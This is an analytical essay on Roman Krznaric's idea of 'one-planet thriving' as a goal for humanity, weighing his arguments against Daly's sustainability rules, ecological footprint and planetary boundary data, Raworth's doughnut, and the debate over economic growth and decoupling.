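# Roman Krznaric's "one-planet thriving" as a goal for humanity

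## Why Krznaric thinks long-term thinking needs a shared goal

One-planet thriving, the goal that the philosopher Roman Krznaric proposes for humanity, is to meet human needs within the means of the one planet known to sustain life. He set it out in *The Good Ancestor* (2020), a book for general readers about why modern societies neglect the distant future and how they might learn to plan for it. Krznaric has a doctorate in political sociology, founded the Empathy Museum, and is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes very long-term thinking and published his summary of the book's argument. The book's title comes from Jonas Salk, who developed the first safe polio vaccine and believed that the most important question people can ask themselves is whether they are being good ancestors. According to *Book review* (Logan, 2022), Krznaric turns this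 into the practical question of how we can be good ancestors.

Krznaric proposes six ways of "thinking long", by which he means thinking at least a hundred years ahead. They are deep-time humility (seeing how brief human history is in cosmic time), a legacy mindset (wanting to be remembered well by people one will never meet), intergenerational justice (asking what the living owe to those who come later), cathedral thinking (starting projects that will outlast their founders), holistic forecasting (mapping several possible paths for civilisation) and a transcendent goal. The transcendent goal is an ultimate purpose, larger than any one life, that gives long-term action its direction. Krznaric proposes one-planet thriving as this goal.

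Krznaric pairs each of his six ways of thinking long-term with a driver of short-termism. In Logan's list of the pairs, deep-time humility is set against the tyranny of the clock, intergenerational justice against politicians' fixation on the next election, and the transcendent goal against "perpetual progress", the pursuit of endless economic growth. Unlike clocks and phones, growth is itself a purpose, and governments have pursued it for generations. Krznaric's essay for the Long Now Foundation describes material progress as a goal that served people well in the past but now does damage. So on his account modern societies already have an ultimate goal, what the ancient Greeks called a telos, but it is the wrong one. A government that planned further ahead without changing that goal would simply plan for growth over a century.

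### The argument in steps

Krznaric gave a fuller spoken version of the argument in 2020 to the podcaster Luke Robert Mason, in *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*. Taken together with the essay, it comes to four claims:

1. A long time horizon can serve any end, good or bad, so long-term thinking needs a direction.
2. A person needs a purpose larger than the self to have a meaningful life.
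3. The human species needs such a purpose too.
4. People want many different futures, but one goal should guide them all.

Krznaric uses several examples to show that long-term thinking can serve bad ends. Gus Levy, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, once boasted that the firm was "long-term greedy, not short-term greedy". Hitler hoped to found a Thousand Year Reich. Krznaric also cites dictators who try to hand power down through their families, as in North Korea.

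That much is hard to dispute, but the examples of Levy and Hitler don't fully support Krznaric's claim that long-term thinking needs a shared goal, because both men had a direction. The Reich was a purpose larger than any one life, and its followers treated it as sacred, so it meets the bare definition of a transcendent goal. But it lacked any regard for the people outside it. Krznaric also objects to Levy on grounds of justice when he says that this kind of foresight will do no good for the nearly seven trillion people who, on one projection, will be born over the next 50,000 years. In the Long Now Foundation essay, he says both intergenerational justice and a transcendent goal should guide cathedral thinking, but justice alone would rule out both Levy's and Hitler's aims.

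In *Book Review*, Jones (2020) treats the goal as a guide for pursuing justice, and says good ancestors should hand on a world whose finite resources can still meet people's needs. This adds something, because a demand for fairness alone leaves open what a fair inheritance contains. Economists who discount the future, giving less weight to people's welfare the further off it lies, often reason that later generations will have more wealth and better technology to deal with their problems, and one could call that fair. Krznaric replies, in the interview with Mason, that no amount of money can reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Under the goal, things like the ice sheet that have no substitute must survive.

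Krznaric derives ecological limits from a moral rule (treat future generations as you would want past ones to have treated you) and a factual claim about what money cannot replace. Anyone who accepts both will arrive at those limits without needing a telos, or ultimate goal. If the goal adds anything, it is probably motivation. Derek Sivers's reading notes on *The Good Ancestor* include a passage on utopias that fits this reading. In it, a walker takes ten steps towards utopia, which moves ten steps further away, and its use is to keep the walker moving. The comparison is imperfect, since a society could reach the point of living within the planet's means and would then have to stay there.

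### From one person's purpose to a species'

Krznaric bases his claim about motivation on the work of Viktor Frankl, the Austrian psychiatrist and Holocaust survivor who wrote *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946). Krznaric takes from Frankl the idea that individuals need a goal beyond themselves for their lives to have meaning, such as curing cancer or keeping a family business alive. "It doesn't matter what it is," he told Mason, and immediately added that the species needs a telos too.

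Krznaric moves too quickly from Frankl's patients to humanity as a whole. Aeon's *What Viktor Frankl's Logotherapy Can Offer in the Anthropocene* (2020) quotes Frankl on how many of his patients complained of feeling that their lives were totally meaningless. A person can feel this and recover, but humanity has no mind to feel it and no will to adopt a purpose as a cure. Firms and states at least have boards and parliaments that can decide for them, while humanity has no comparable body.

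Krznaric's own examples reveal a second gap. The psychology supports having some purpose but gives no reason for everyone to have the same one. If it does not matter which purpose a person has, eight billion people with eight billion different purposes would satisfy Frankl. But Krznaric thinks the content of the species' purpose matters a great deal, and he rejects several candidates.

Krznaric could repair the argument by dropping the idea that a species has needs and saying instead that individuals find meaning in joining a common effort, especially now. The Aeon essay links present-day despair to failing democracies and a collapsing biosphere, and a planetary goal might well help people who despair about the planet. This is a plausible empirical claim, but someone would have to test it.

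The other way to fix the idea of a "goal for humanity" is to treat it as shorthand for an aim that many separate groups hold at once. The eradication of smallpox is among the successes that Jones mentions from the book, and Krznaric often cites the British suffragettes, who formed their first organisation in 1867 and needed more than fifty years to win the vote. Neither example requires us to suppose a collective will. But both efforts could stop once they had succeeded. Living within the Earth's limits has no end point, so each generation would have to take up the aim again, and those who declined would still use the same atmosphere as everyone else.

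Krznaric also cites the astronomer Carl Sagan in support of this step. In the Long Now Foundation essay, he credits Sagan with the view that every society needs a telos, "a long-term goal and a sacred project". Sagan's phrase comes from a surprising context near the end of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he quotes the scholar Charles Lindholm, who had written that the decline of tradition and religion left modern Western society without a telos. Sagan replies that it is healthy to keep human frailty in mind and worries about people who aspire to be "god-like", but then says that we do have a long-term goal and a sacred project before us, which is to settle other worlds.

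The diagnosis is Lindholm's and concerns the modern West, so the passage does not claim that every society needs a telos. Sagan's sacred project is settling other worlds, which Krznaric wants humanity to put off until it has learned to live within the limits of this planet. Krznaric can borrow Sagan's phrase without accepting his conclusion, but Sagan's authority counts for little here, since they disagree about which project should be sacred, though both think humanity should have one. Krznaric can fairly take from Sagan a description of what such a project would have to achieve. Sagan held that settling other worlds would unify nations and ethnic groups, bind the generations together and demand wisdom as well as cleverness. He did not show that it would, and one-planet thriving would have to do the same things.

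### One goal for many futures

Mason suggested that there is no single future, because people want different ones, and asked Krznaric whether a unified view of where humanity should go is even possible. Krznaric agreed that people want very different futures, giving the example of a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and a Black Lives Matter campaigner. He counts both transhumanists and Black Lives Matter campaigners among his "time rebels", the people now fighting short-termism. He offered the six ways of thinking long partly because people come to the subject by different routes. But he still thought humanity needs a single guiding goal, and said of people's differing visions that "they can all fit pretty much within that".

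People may not need a single shared goal, since they constantly cooperate without one. Drivers obey the same traffic laws on the way to different places, and trading partners keep contracts while wanting opposite things from them. According to Sivers's notes, Krznaric's book includes a way to find such rules, the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". In this thought experiment, people choose how to distribute society's resources without knowing their future wealth, sex, talents or values. If they also didn't know their generation, they would have good reason to forbid any generation from exhausting the soil or destabilising the climate, and they could agree on that without sharing an ultimate purpose.

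Krznaric replies that all visions can fit within the goal, which comes close to conceding that one-planet thriving is a boundary. Read that way, it limits how far people may go in pursuing whatever they want, and pluralists have little reason to object. But it is then no longer a telos in Frankl's or Sagan's sense, because people don't find the meaning of life in a limit. Krznaric often asks for more than a boundary. He wants societies to stop depending on growth and to put Earth's affairs in order before turning to other planets, but each added requirement leaves room for fewer visions.

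Fin Moorhouse shares Krznaric's concern for the long term but dislikes his goal. Reviewing the book on Goodreads in January 2021, Moorhouse called it "strangely pessimistic about human ingenuity" and complained that it emphasised degrowth and belt-tightening and showed almost no interest in space colonisation or transhumanism. In a friendlier review, Resilience's *The Good Ancestor* (2021), the reviewer doubts that anyone would reject the duty to consider future people, but also doubts that anyone would agree with everything else Krznaric says. Two reviews are thin evidence, but they suggest that readers agree more easily on justice between generations than on the goal.

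One-planet thriving also has many rivals. In the essay, Krznaric considers material progress and a destiny in the stars. Mason takes three more from the book: "techno-escape" to other planets, a "techno-split" between enhanced and ordinary humans, and the "techno-fix", such as engineering the climate. Sivers's notes add a "survival mode", which Krznaric treats as a denial that change can happen. People hold these visions as ultimate ends or as conditions of survival. Someone who believes that humans must leave Earth soon to survive cannot accept a goal that requires them to wait.

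People often worry that a single purpose for everyone would involve coercion, and Krznaric answers this worry well. When Mason suggested taking ecological questions away from elected governments and deciding them by authority, Krznaric disagreed. He said that dictatorships perform badly on long-term policy, and that citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen at random from the public, should make such decisions. This protects people from having the goal forced on them, but it also means that an assembly might consider one-planet thriving and prefer something else. Krznaric seems willing to leave the matter open. One of the book's questions for reflection, reproduced in *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?*, is what the reader thinks the ultimate goal of the human species should be, which allows any answer except that there is no such goal.

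### The sacred, for a secular writer

Krznaric describes himself as secular, though "transcendent" is a religious-sounding word. Part of what he means is that a goal should matter after a person's death and extend beyond family feeling to include strangers in the far future as well as one's own grandchildren. In the conversation with Mason, he also observes that most religions include some sense of the long term, and he asks what a non-believer could have in its place.

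Krznaric finds an answer in *Blessed Unrest*, the environmentalist Paul Hawken's book about the hundreds of thousands of environmental organisations that have sprung up around the world over half a century. Krznaric took from Hawken the idea that all of these groups, religious or not, worship one deity, Gaia, the living Earth, whether or not they mention it in their mission statements. This is Krznaric's own interpretation, and a generous one, since plenty of people campaign against air pollution because it makes their children ill. Mason recalled James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, saying that he had meant the name only as a metaphor.

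Krznaric then describes asking Richard Dawkins, the biologist and well-known atheist, whether there might be a case, in an ecological crisis, for people to develop a spiritual connection with the living world, simply to motivate them to care for it. He expected Dawkins to dismiss the idea. In what Krznaric calls a slight paraphrase, Dawkins answered that he would rather make the scientific arguments but could see instrumental reasons for encouraging such a connection. Krznaric called this an "incredible admission" and said it strengthened his belief in one-planet thriving as an ultimate goal.

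Dawkins allowed only that reverence for the Earth might be useful, as a placebo might be. If people should treat the planet as sacred because doing so keeps it habitable, then reverence is only a means to habitability. The religious language is also hard to reconcile with the promise that all visions can fit. Neither a Muslim nor a Catholic could worship Gaia, though both may gladly accept limits on what humans take from the Earth, and Krznaric himself points to the Pope's encyclical on solidarity between generations.

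Krznaric finds better support in the biologist Janine Benyus, a founder of biomimicry, the practice of copying nature's designs. Benyus asks how other species last for ten thousand generations when no parent can look after such distant descendants, and answers that they take care of the place that will take care of their offspring. Krznaric concludes that people should fall in love with a meadow or a river, which requires no deity and which many people have already done. But while love of a river will move someone to defend it, that love may do nothing about emissions whose effects fall on another continent.

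## What "one-planet thriving" means and how it is measured

Krznaric has described one-planet thriving in several ways, with different requirements. In the Long Now Foundation essay, the goal is to live within the planet's biocapacity, meaning the resources its ecosystems can regenerate and the waste they can absorb in a year. He told Mason that people must learn to live within the Earth's boundaries, and spoke of "thriving in balance". Neither definition requires people to have enough to eat.

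The words about human needs come from Kate Raworth, an economist who is married to Krznaric. In a 2021 conversation with both of them on Resilience's podcast *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, Raworth said her work aims to meet the needs of all people within the means of the living planet. Krznaric recalled a similar idea from the UN's Brundtland Commission, that people today should meet their needs without stopping later generations from meeting theirs. The couple's joint talk for the Long Now Foundation, *What Doughnut Economics Can Learn From History* (2024), looked at past societies for ways of living that were both ecologically safe and socially just. Its announcement extends the hope of flourishing beyond people to "all other living things".

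The goal therefore has two conditions. "One planet" limits how much people take from the Earth, and "thriving" sets a minimum for how well they live. A world of eight billion destitute people could meet the first condition, and so could a world with no people. Krznaric obviously wants neither, so his goal needs the second condition even where he doesn't state it.

### The ceiling: Daly's rules

Krznaric credits the ceiling to Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics, which treats the economy as one part of a finite natural world. *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development* (Daly, 1990) gives two rules for renewable resources: people should harvest them at the rate they regenerate, and emit waste at the rate ecosystems can assimilate it. Daly regarded both capacities as natural capital, and running them down as using up that capital.

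Suppose a forest holds 100,000 cubic metres of timber and grows by 3 per cent a year. Its owners can cut 3,000 cubic metres every year indefinitely. If they cut 4,000 instead, the forest holds 99,000 after a year and grows by only 2,970 the next. The gap between cutting and growth widens every year, and the timber runs out in year 47. For most of that time, the owners would look richer than more careful neighbours.

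The harvest rule keeps a forest at its present size but doesn't specify what size it should be. Owners who had already felled half the forest could cut 1,500 cubic metres a year and still comply. Daly recognised this problem and wanted people to maintain natural capital at its optimal level. Krznaric's summary omits this point, which matters a lot to descendants because they would presumably rather inherit the whole forest.

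Krznaric also leaves out Daly's rule for resources that don't regenerate. Read literally, Krznaric's instruction to use no more than the Earth can naturally regenerate would ban copper mining, and with it most of the wiring that a society without fossil fuels would need. Daly allowed people to deplete such resources no faster than they create renewable substitutes, and called this "quasi-sustainable". The owners of an oil well, for instance, would spend part of their net receipts and invest the rest in a renewable source of fuel. By the time the well ran dry, the new source should yield as much each year as they had been spending.

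Daly credited the economist Salah El Serafy with showing how the split depends on the life of the deposit and the growth rate of the substitute. In a simple version, if the deposit lasts *n* years and the investment grows at a rate *r*, the share of receipts that the owners can spend is:

1 − 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ

If a well earns $100 million a year for 30 years and the owners' investments grow by 3 per cent a year, they can spend about $59 million a year and must invest the remaining $41 million. If the well lasted 60 years, they could spend $83 million a year. Daly left open whether the substitute must do the same job as the resource or merely produce the same value, and suggested trying the second, looser requirement first. He made an exception for coal because the capacity to absorb its waste runs out before the coal does, and said the matching investment should go into absorbing carbon dioxide.

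All three rules assume that machines can rarely replace natural capital. Daly's example is that a builder can't make a house with half the lumber by buying more saws. Bigger nets don't help either once the fish are gone. Krznaric's remark that money cannot refreeze Greenland is a specific case of the same assumption.

### Counting Earths

The ecological footprint is an attempt to turn Daly's harvest and waste rules into a single number. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel popularised it in the 1990s. Analysts add up the land and sea area needed to supply what people consume and to absorb their carbon dioxide, then compare it with the productive area that exists, called biocapacity. Both areas are in global hectares, which are hectares of world-average productivity. Rees and Wackernagel (2013), in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, put humanity's footprint in 2008 at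 18.2 billion global hectares and the Earth's biocapacity at 12 billion. Dividing the footprint by the biocapacity gives about 1.5 Earths.

Krznaric's figure in 2020 was 1.6 Earths. At that rate, humanity uses up the year's budget in 228 days (365 ÷ 1.6), by 16 August. His figure was lower than the one then in circulation. The World Economic Forum's *The Earth has already used up its resources for the year* (2019) gave 1.75 Earths and 29 July. Krznaric warned Mason that the answer depends on how one measures it.

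The Global Footprint Network's *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 falls on July 30* (2026) gives a current figure of 1.73 Earths and an overshoot date of 30 July. That is six days later than the date announced for 2025, even though overshoot worsened. A higher estimate of how much carbon the ocean can absorb, together with smaller corrections, made the date eight days later, while real deterioration made it two days earlier. The network revises past years in the same way, so the difference between Krznaric's 1.6 and the current 1.73 is not evidence of a trend. On the revised series, 2026 is the worst year so far, and the accumulated overshoot since the early 1970s equals 20.6 years of the planet's entire biological production.

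In *Does the Shoe Fit?*, Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues criticised the way the accounts produce this overshoot, pointing out that almost all of it comes from carbon. Cropland, grazing land and built-up land can hardly show a deficit, because the method sets demand on them nearly equal to supply. Forests and fishing grounds showed a surplus. The carbon footprint is the area of forest needed to absorb the emissions that the ocean doesn't, at an assumed rate of 0.97 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. At 2.6 tonnes, a rate that many plantations exceed, the entire overshoot disappears. By this arithmetic, planting eucalyptus on less than half the area of the United States would bring humanity back to one Earth, though ecologists would not recommend it.

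Carbon is still the largest part of the footprint, at 61 per cent in 2026, or about 1.06 of the 1.73 Earths. The remaining 0.67 of an Earth covers all the food, timber, fibre and building land that people use.

Rees and Wackernagel replied that they use the rate at which existing forests absorb carbon, and that if forests took up 2.6 tonnes a hectare, carbon dioxide would not be building up in the air. They also said that the accounts leave out soil degradation and overfishing because consistent global data are lacking, and that including them would show a larger overshoot. The critics held to their main points in a rejoinder, *The ecological footprint remains a misleading metric of global sustainability* (2013).

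I think Rees and Wackernagel are right about the forests, since a measure of present demand should use present forests. But their admission about soil and fish is awkward for Krznaric, because exhausted soils and emptied fisheries clearly break Daly's harvest rule and the footprint barely reflects them. Prospect's *On climate, perfect is the enemy of good* (2025) defends Earth Overshoot Day as a reliable enough indicator of overconsumption. That is fair if the aim is to show that humanity is over the ceiling, but a government trying to get back under it would need to know which resources it was running down.

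### Nine ceilings and a floor

Blomqvist and colleagues wanted separate indicators for different kinds of natural capital. The planetary boundaries, which scientists first proposed in 2009, come closer to this. They are estimated safe limits for nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. Their reference point is the Holocene, the mild and fairly steady period of roughly the last 11,700 years, when people developed farming and cities.

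Most of the boundaries concern the state of the Earth, whereas Daly's harvest and waste rules concern yearly flows. For example, the boundary for carbon dioxide is a concentration of 350 parts per million, and the air now holds well over 400. If net emissions stopped tomorrow, humanity would immediately satisfy Daly's waste rule for carbon but remain beyond the boundary for a long time. The boundaries therefore help determine how much natural capital to keep, which the harvest rule does not specify.

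Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, places climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities (synthetic chemicals and other new substances) in the high-risk zone. The boundaries for land use, freshwater and ocean acidification have also been crossed, but the risk is lower. The boundaries for the ozone layer and for particles in the air have not been crossed, and these are the only two areas that have improved in the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

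In 2012, while working at the charity Oxfam, Raworth drew a diagram with the planetary boundaries as its outer ring. The inner ring is a social foundation of minimum standards for needs such as food, health, housing and political voice. People who fall below it are in the hole in the middle, and pressure on the planet beyond the outer ring is overshoot. The space between the rings is the doughnut, where everyone has enough and the Earth stays stable. Krznaric's biocapacity definition sets no minimum standard of living, so he takes one from the doughnut. In the Long Now Foundation essay he also names doughnut economics as one of the models that could put civilisation on a better path.

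The latest global assessment is by Fanning and Raworth (2025), in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, published in *Nature*. They chose 22 social and 13 ecological indicators and followed as many as they could from 2000 to 2022. The social score is simply the percentage of people below a minimum standard. For the ecological score they compare how far an indicator has moved from its pre-industrial level with how far the boundary allows it to move:

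overshoot = (present level − pre-industrial level) / (boundary − pre-industrial level) − 1

For carbon dioxide, the pre-industrial level was about 280 parts per million and a recent level was 416, so the overshoot is 136/70 − 1, or 94 per cent.

Over the period, the median social shortfall fell from 47 to 35 per cent of humanity, which still leaves about three billion people short on a typical indicator. The median ecological overshoot rose from 75 to 96 per cent. Individual indicators varied widely. The share of people without internet access fell from 93 to 37 per cent, while the share living under autocratic governments rose from 46 to 71 per cent. Fanning and Raworth calculate that social progress would have to be about five times faster to end the shortfalls by 2030. They counted at least six boundaries crossed because ocean acidification was still just inside its limit in their data,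 which end in 2022.

Setting the floor takes more moral and political judgement than setting the ceiling. Fanning and Raworth preferred officially recognised standards, mostly from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and they accept that others might choose differently. Their poverty line is half of a country's median household income or at least $15 a day, so in rich countries it rises as incomes rise. They also count perceived corruption, which someone could reasonably call a fault of government rather than an unmet need. Even with these additions, they describe the doughnut as setting "minimal conditions". A person who just meets every standard has escaped deprivation but is still some way from what most people mean by thriving.

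A more serious gap, which Fanning and Raworth acknowledge, is that the doughnut has no traceable link between its rings. It shows that humanity is missing both targets, but not how much energy, land or fertiliser it would take to bring three billion people up to the floor, or whether that would fit under the ceiling. Krznaric's goal depends on it fitting, and showing that it would takes a different kind of research, on the material requirements of a decent life.

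### Two test cases

Fanning and Raworth compared groups of countries, sorted by income per person, for 2017. They gave every person on Earth an equal share of what the planetary boundaries allow. They counted the environmental damage from producing imported goods against the country that consumes them, so a rich country can't improve its score by moving its factories abroad.

| | Poorest 40% of countries | Middle 40% | Richest 20% |
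|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| Median social shortfall | 60% | 29% | 6.6% |
| Median overshoot of equal share | 1% | 96% | 273% |

A typical country in the poorest group is close to its equal share of the planet, exceeding it only on nitrogen and phosphorus, which come mainly from fertiliser. On the typical social indicator, six in ten of its people fall short. The biocapacity definition in Krznaric's essay would make this country nearly a model for the rest of the world, which can't be what he means. The country doesn't meet the definition once it includes the social floor.

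In a typical country in the richest group, most people have what they need, though not all do. For example, 32 per cent of people in this group live in countries with a high homicide rate, almost entirely because of the United States. But the median overshoot is 273 per cent, which means using 3.7 times an equal share. Residents of such a country may well be thriving, but one planet could not support everyone living as they do.

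The two-part definition therefore gives sensible results for both, but it is less helpful about movement between them. If the poor country develops until it resembles the middle group, it halves its shortfall and roughly doubles its use of the planet. Most people, including me, would call that progress, but the definition provides no way to decide how much overshoot a given reduction in poverty justifies. Daly at least faced this difficulty, arguing that once total resource use has a limit, serious poverty reduction will need redistribution and population control, and that politicians find both too radical to mention openly.

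The verdicts also depend on the choice of equal shares. Earth has one atmosphere, so setting a national limit requires a rule for dividing it. Equal shares are the obvious rule for a goal for all humanity, but a country that industrialised late could argue for a larger share now because others used so much of the atmosphere before it.

### From doing less harm to repair

Under Daly's harvest rule, the owners of a half-felled forest could keep it half-felled for ever. In a regenerative economy, which restores the living systems it draws on, they would have to let it regrow. If they took only a third of each year's growth, the forest would expand by 2 per cent a year and return to its full size in 35 years. Seven boundaries have already been crossed, so holding the Earth in its present state would preserve the damage, and one-planet thriving has to mean something like this regrowth.

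Krznaric models such an economy on the care for place that Benyus sees in other species. Raworth introduced him to Benyus's work. In the conversation with Mason, he adds that life has learned to "create conditions conducive to life" and that animals tend not to foul their own nests.

As a claim about biology, this overstates how well species look after their habitats. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. They multiplied to about 6,000, stripped the island of lichen, and almost all starved in a single winter. When animals do live within their means, it is usually because predators, disease and hunger limit their numbers. And the species alive today are the ones whose habits didn't destroy their habitat, so their survival isn't evidence that they were looking after it. The idea works much better as a design standard for judging whether a farm or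 factory leaves its surroundings more able to support life. The Global Footprint Network similarly proposes that businesses calling themselves regenerative or circular should be able to show that they reduce global overshoot.

Krznaric and Raworth both use Amsterdam as their example of a government trying this. In April 2020, at the height of its first Covid outbreak, the city launched a strategy based on the doughnut. It aimed to make 10 per cent of its purchasing contracts circular by 2022, and to reuse, repair or recycle half of the materials used in the city by 2030 and all of them by 2050. It also planned to get rid of fossil-fuel vehicles by 2030.

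In the Resilience conversation a year later, Raworth had mostly reactions to report. Designers and planners had groaned at the new building rules, then found that they had skills other cities would want. After the *Guardian* covered the plan, officials from around the world got in touch to ask how they could do the same. Fanning and Raworth now count more than 50 city and district governments that have begun to build the doughnut into their policies. They also say it would still be valuable to study that experience, which suggests that good evidence on results is scarce. The idea has clearly spread, but that doesn't show whether fewer people in Amsterdam fall below the floor or whether the city puts less pressure on the planet.

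Meeting its materials targets would not show that Amsterdam had achieved one-planet thriving. A city that starts recycling half of its materials but doubles the total it uses still needs as much new material as before. Recycling rates also leave out emissions from residents' flights and imported food, and have little to do with whether people can afford the rent.

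## Economic growth as a rival goal

Amsterdam's planners work under a national government that, like almost every other, wants its economy to grow. Raworth (2024) wrote in the *Guardian* that progress meant economic growth in the twentieth century, and that politicians prescribed more of it for every problem from poverty to pollution, however rich their country already was. Krznaric wants one-planet thriving to replace this ideal of perpetual progress, which is a strong rival because so much of it worked.

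The best-known recent defence of progress is *Enlightenment Now* (2018) by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Two centuries ago about 90 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty, and by the time Pinker wrote, about 10 per cent did. Average life expectancy worldwide had risen from around 30 years to just over 70. Pinker also argues that people start to care about clean rivers once they have enough to eat, and that rich countries can afford cleaner technology. He takes climate change seriously and supports carbon pricing and nuclear power.

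In *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024), the economist Daniel Susskind argues that growth might continue for a very long time because it comes mainly from new ideas, which don't run out as copper does. Once someone works out how to make a better battery, every factory in the world can use the method at the same time. GDP measures the value of what people buy, not its weight, so a finite planet doesn't automatically limit it.

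Krznaric acknowledged to Mason that material progress has "delivered the goods to many people", and that his own partner would quite likely have died in childbirth before modern science and public health. But he thinks it is dangerous to believe that growth can go on for ever, and he compares Pinker to a child who keeps blowing up a balloon without realising it could pop.

Krznaric's balloon image is unfair to Pinker, who wants a price on carbon because he sees a danger. It also obscures the disagreement between the two sides. A balloon has only one size, but an economy can be measured in money or in tonnes of material and joules of energy, and only its physical size puts pressure on the planet. Krznaric is right about the balloon if the two sizes always grow together, but Susskind thinks an economy can grow in money terms without growing physically.

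### Breakdown, Reform and Transformation

In his Long Now Foundation essay, Krznaric draws three curves for the future of civilisation. In Breakdown, societies go on pursuing material progress until their institutions collapse. In Reform, governments respond to crises with piecemeal, inadequate measures that only postpone the collapse. In Transformation, which he favours, societies change their values and institutions and adopt post-growth economics, which neither aims for rising GDP nor requires it. Disruptions such as a pandemic or a new technology give people a chance to move from one curve to another. Krznaric considers Reform more likely than Breakdown and places "green growth", the hope that GDP can rise while environmental damage falls, under Reform.

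Krznaric places green growth under Reform, which he defines as inadequate, so he assumes that green growth fails instead of showing it. His diagram has no place for a country that gets rich and brings its environmental damage within safe limits. He also lists a Green New Deal under Transformation, though many of its supporters promise jobs and growth.

People can disagree about growth on three separate questions: whether it is worth wanting for its own sake, whether anyone needs it as a means to something else, and whether it can continue within ecological limits.

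Hardly anyone defends growth for its own sake. Pinker values health, knowledge and long life, and cares about GDP because it tends to come with them. Krznaric's criticism applies better to governments that treat any fall in GDP as a failure. The anthropologist Jason Hickel points out in Resilience's *Degrowth* (2020) that privatising Britain's National Health Service would raise GDP while leaving fewer people able to get treatment. So one-planet thriving is a much better ultimate goal than growth. But someone could agree with this and still think that growth is the only way to get everyone fed.

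### Who still needs growth?

*A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues, 2018) examined whether any country meets its people's needs within its fair share of the planet. It compared about 150 countries against 11 social thresholds and seven ecological limits, dividing each limit equally among the world's people. No country met all the thresholds within all the limits. Vietnam did unusually well, reaching six social thresholds while exceeding only the limit on carbon dioxide. The paper estimated that everyone could have enough food, sanitation and electricity within the limits, but that giving everyone high life satisfaction would take two to six times the sustainable level of resources unless countries got better at turning resources into well-being.

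A 2022 study by Fanning, O'Neill and colleagues tracked more than 140 countries from 1992 to 2015 and found that they tended to cross ecological limits faster than they reached social thresholds. Both studies are evidence against the idea that ordinary development leads into the doughnut. They don't show that getting there is impossible, because they record what countries did with the technology and politics they had, and solar power was expensive for most of that period.

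Other researchers start from needs and work out the resources required. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) calculated the energy needed to provide a decent life, including housing, food, clinics, schools and transport, for 10 billion people in 2050. Their total was about 150 exajoules a year, or 15 gigajoules per person, which Hickel puts at 60 per cent less than the world uses now. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assumed that everyone uses the most efficient technology available and that consumption is almost equal. Schlesier and colleagues (2024) concluded that a similar minimum fits within the planetary boundaries, provided that energy is free of fossil fuels and people eat mostly plants.

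These models link the social floor to the ecological ceiling, which the global doughnut does not do. One-planet thriving looks physically possible, at least if thriving means a decent minimum standard of living, but it would require distributing goods more evenly than any large society ever has.

The models also clearly show that poor countries need to produce more. Average income in Sudan is about €51 per person a month, and nobody in this dispute thinks that is enough to provide clinics and schools. Krznaric's goal includes a social floor, so it requires growth in Sudan, whatever he says about perpetual progress in general.

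The disagreement is mainly about rich countries. Hickel points out that Portugal has better social outcomes than the United States with 65 per cent less GDP per person, and concludes that $38,000 of each American's yearly income is effectively wasted. He also says that countries can do well on all the main social indicators with as little as $10,000 per person. The comparison shows that the United States gets poor value for its money, but not that Americans could give up the $38,000 without harm, since their pensions, debts and jobs all depend on an economy of roughly its present size. Portugal also uses medicines and machines that richer countries paid to invent. Post-growth economists accept the point about pensions and jobs, but see it as a reason to redesign the institutions that depend on growth.

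### Can GDP keep rising within the limits?

Economists say that GDP decouples from emissions or resource use when GDP grows faster. Decoupling is relative if emissions or resource use still grow, but more slowly than GDP, and absolute if they fall while GDP rises. Only the absolute kind can bring humanity back within an environmental limit it has already exceeded.

If a country has to cut its emissions by 95 per cent in 25 years and its economy doesn't grow, its emissions per unit of GDP must fall by about 11 per cent a year. With 2 per cent growth they must fall by 13 per cent a year, so giving up growth lowers the required rate by only about 2 percentage points. If the country manages to reduce emissions per unit of GDP by only 3 per cent a year, its total emissions fall by about 1 per cent a year with 2 per cent growth and by 3 per cent without growth. Growth therefore hinders emissions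 cuts most when clean technology is spreading slowly.

Absolute decoupling has spread slowly so far. Vogel and Hickel (2023) found 11 rich countries that achieved it between 2013 and 2019, even after counting the emissions from making their imports. At the rates they achieved, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent. Post-growth economists no longer deny that absolute decoupling of carbon happens. Timothée Parrique, in *A response to the World Inequality Lab* (2026), grants that several rich countries have done it, but argues that the cuts are far too slow and that there has been no similar decoupling for most other kinds of environmental pressure.

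*The Global Justice Report*, by the Global Justice Project, is the most detailed recent attempt to combine growth with a climate limit. The World Inequality Lab, a group of economists, published it in June 2026, and Thomas Piketty, Lucas Chancel and five colleagues coordinated it. In their preferred scenario, average income in every country reaches €60,000 per person a year by 2100, slightly above today's level in North America. The poorest regions grow by 3 to 4 per cent a year, and the richest by 0 to 0.5 per cent.

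The plan combines fast decarbonisation with social changes called "sufficiency". Fossil fuels' share of energy use falls from 69 per cent to under 20 per cent by 2050 and later to zero. Working hours fall from about 2,100 a year to 1,000, people spend less on goods and more on health and education, and they eat much less meat so that forests can regrow. Piketty and his colleagues compared this plan with futures in which people keep working long hours and the world economy grows about twice as large. The table gives the warming they project for 2100 if energy systems change slowly (roughly current policies), at an intermediate speed (current pledges) or fast.

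| | Slow | Intermediate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High growth, no sufficiency | 4.8–4.9°C | 4.1–4.2°C | 2.6°C |
| €60,000 for all, with sufficiency | 3.3°C | 2.7°C | 1.8°C |

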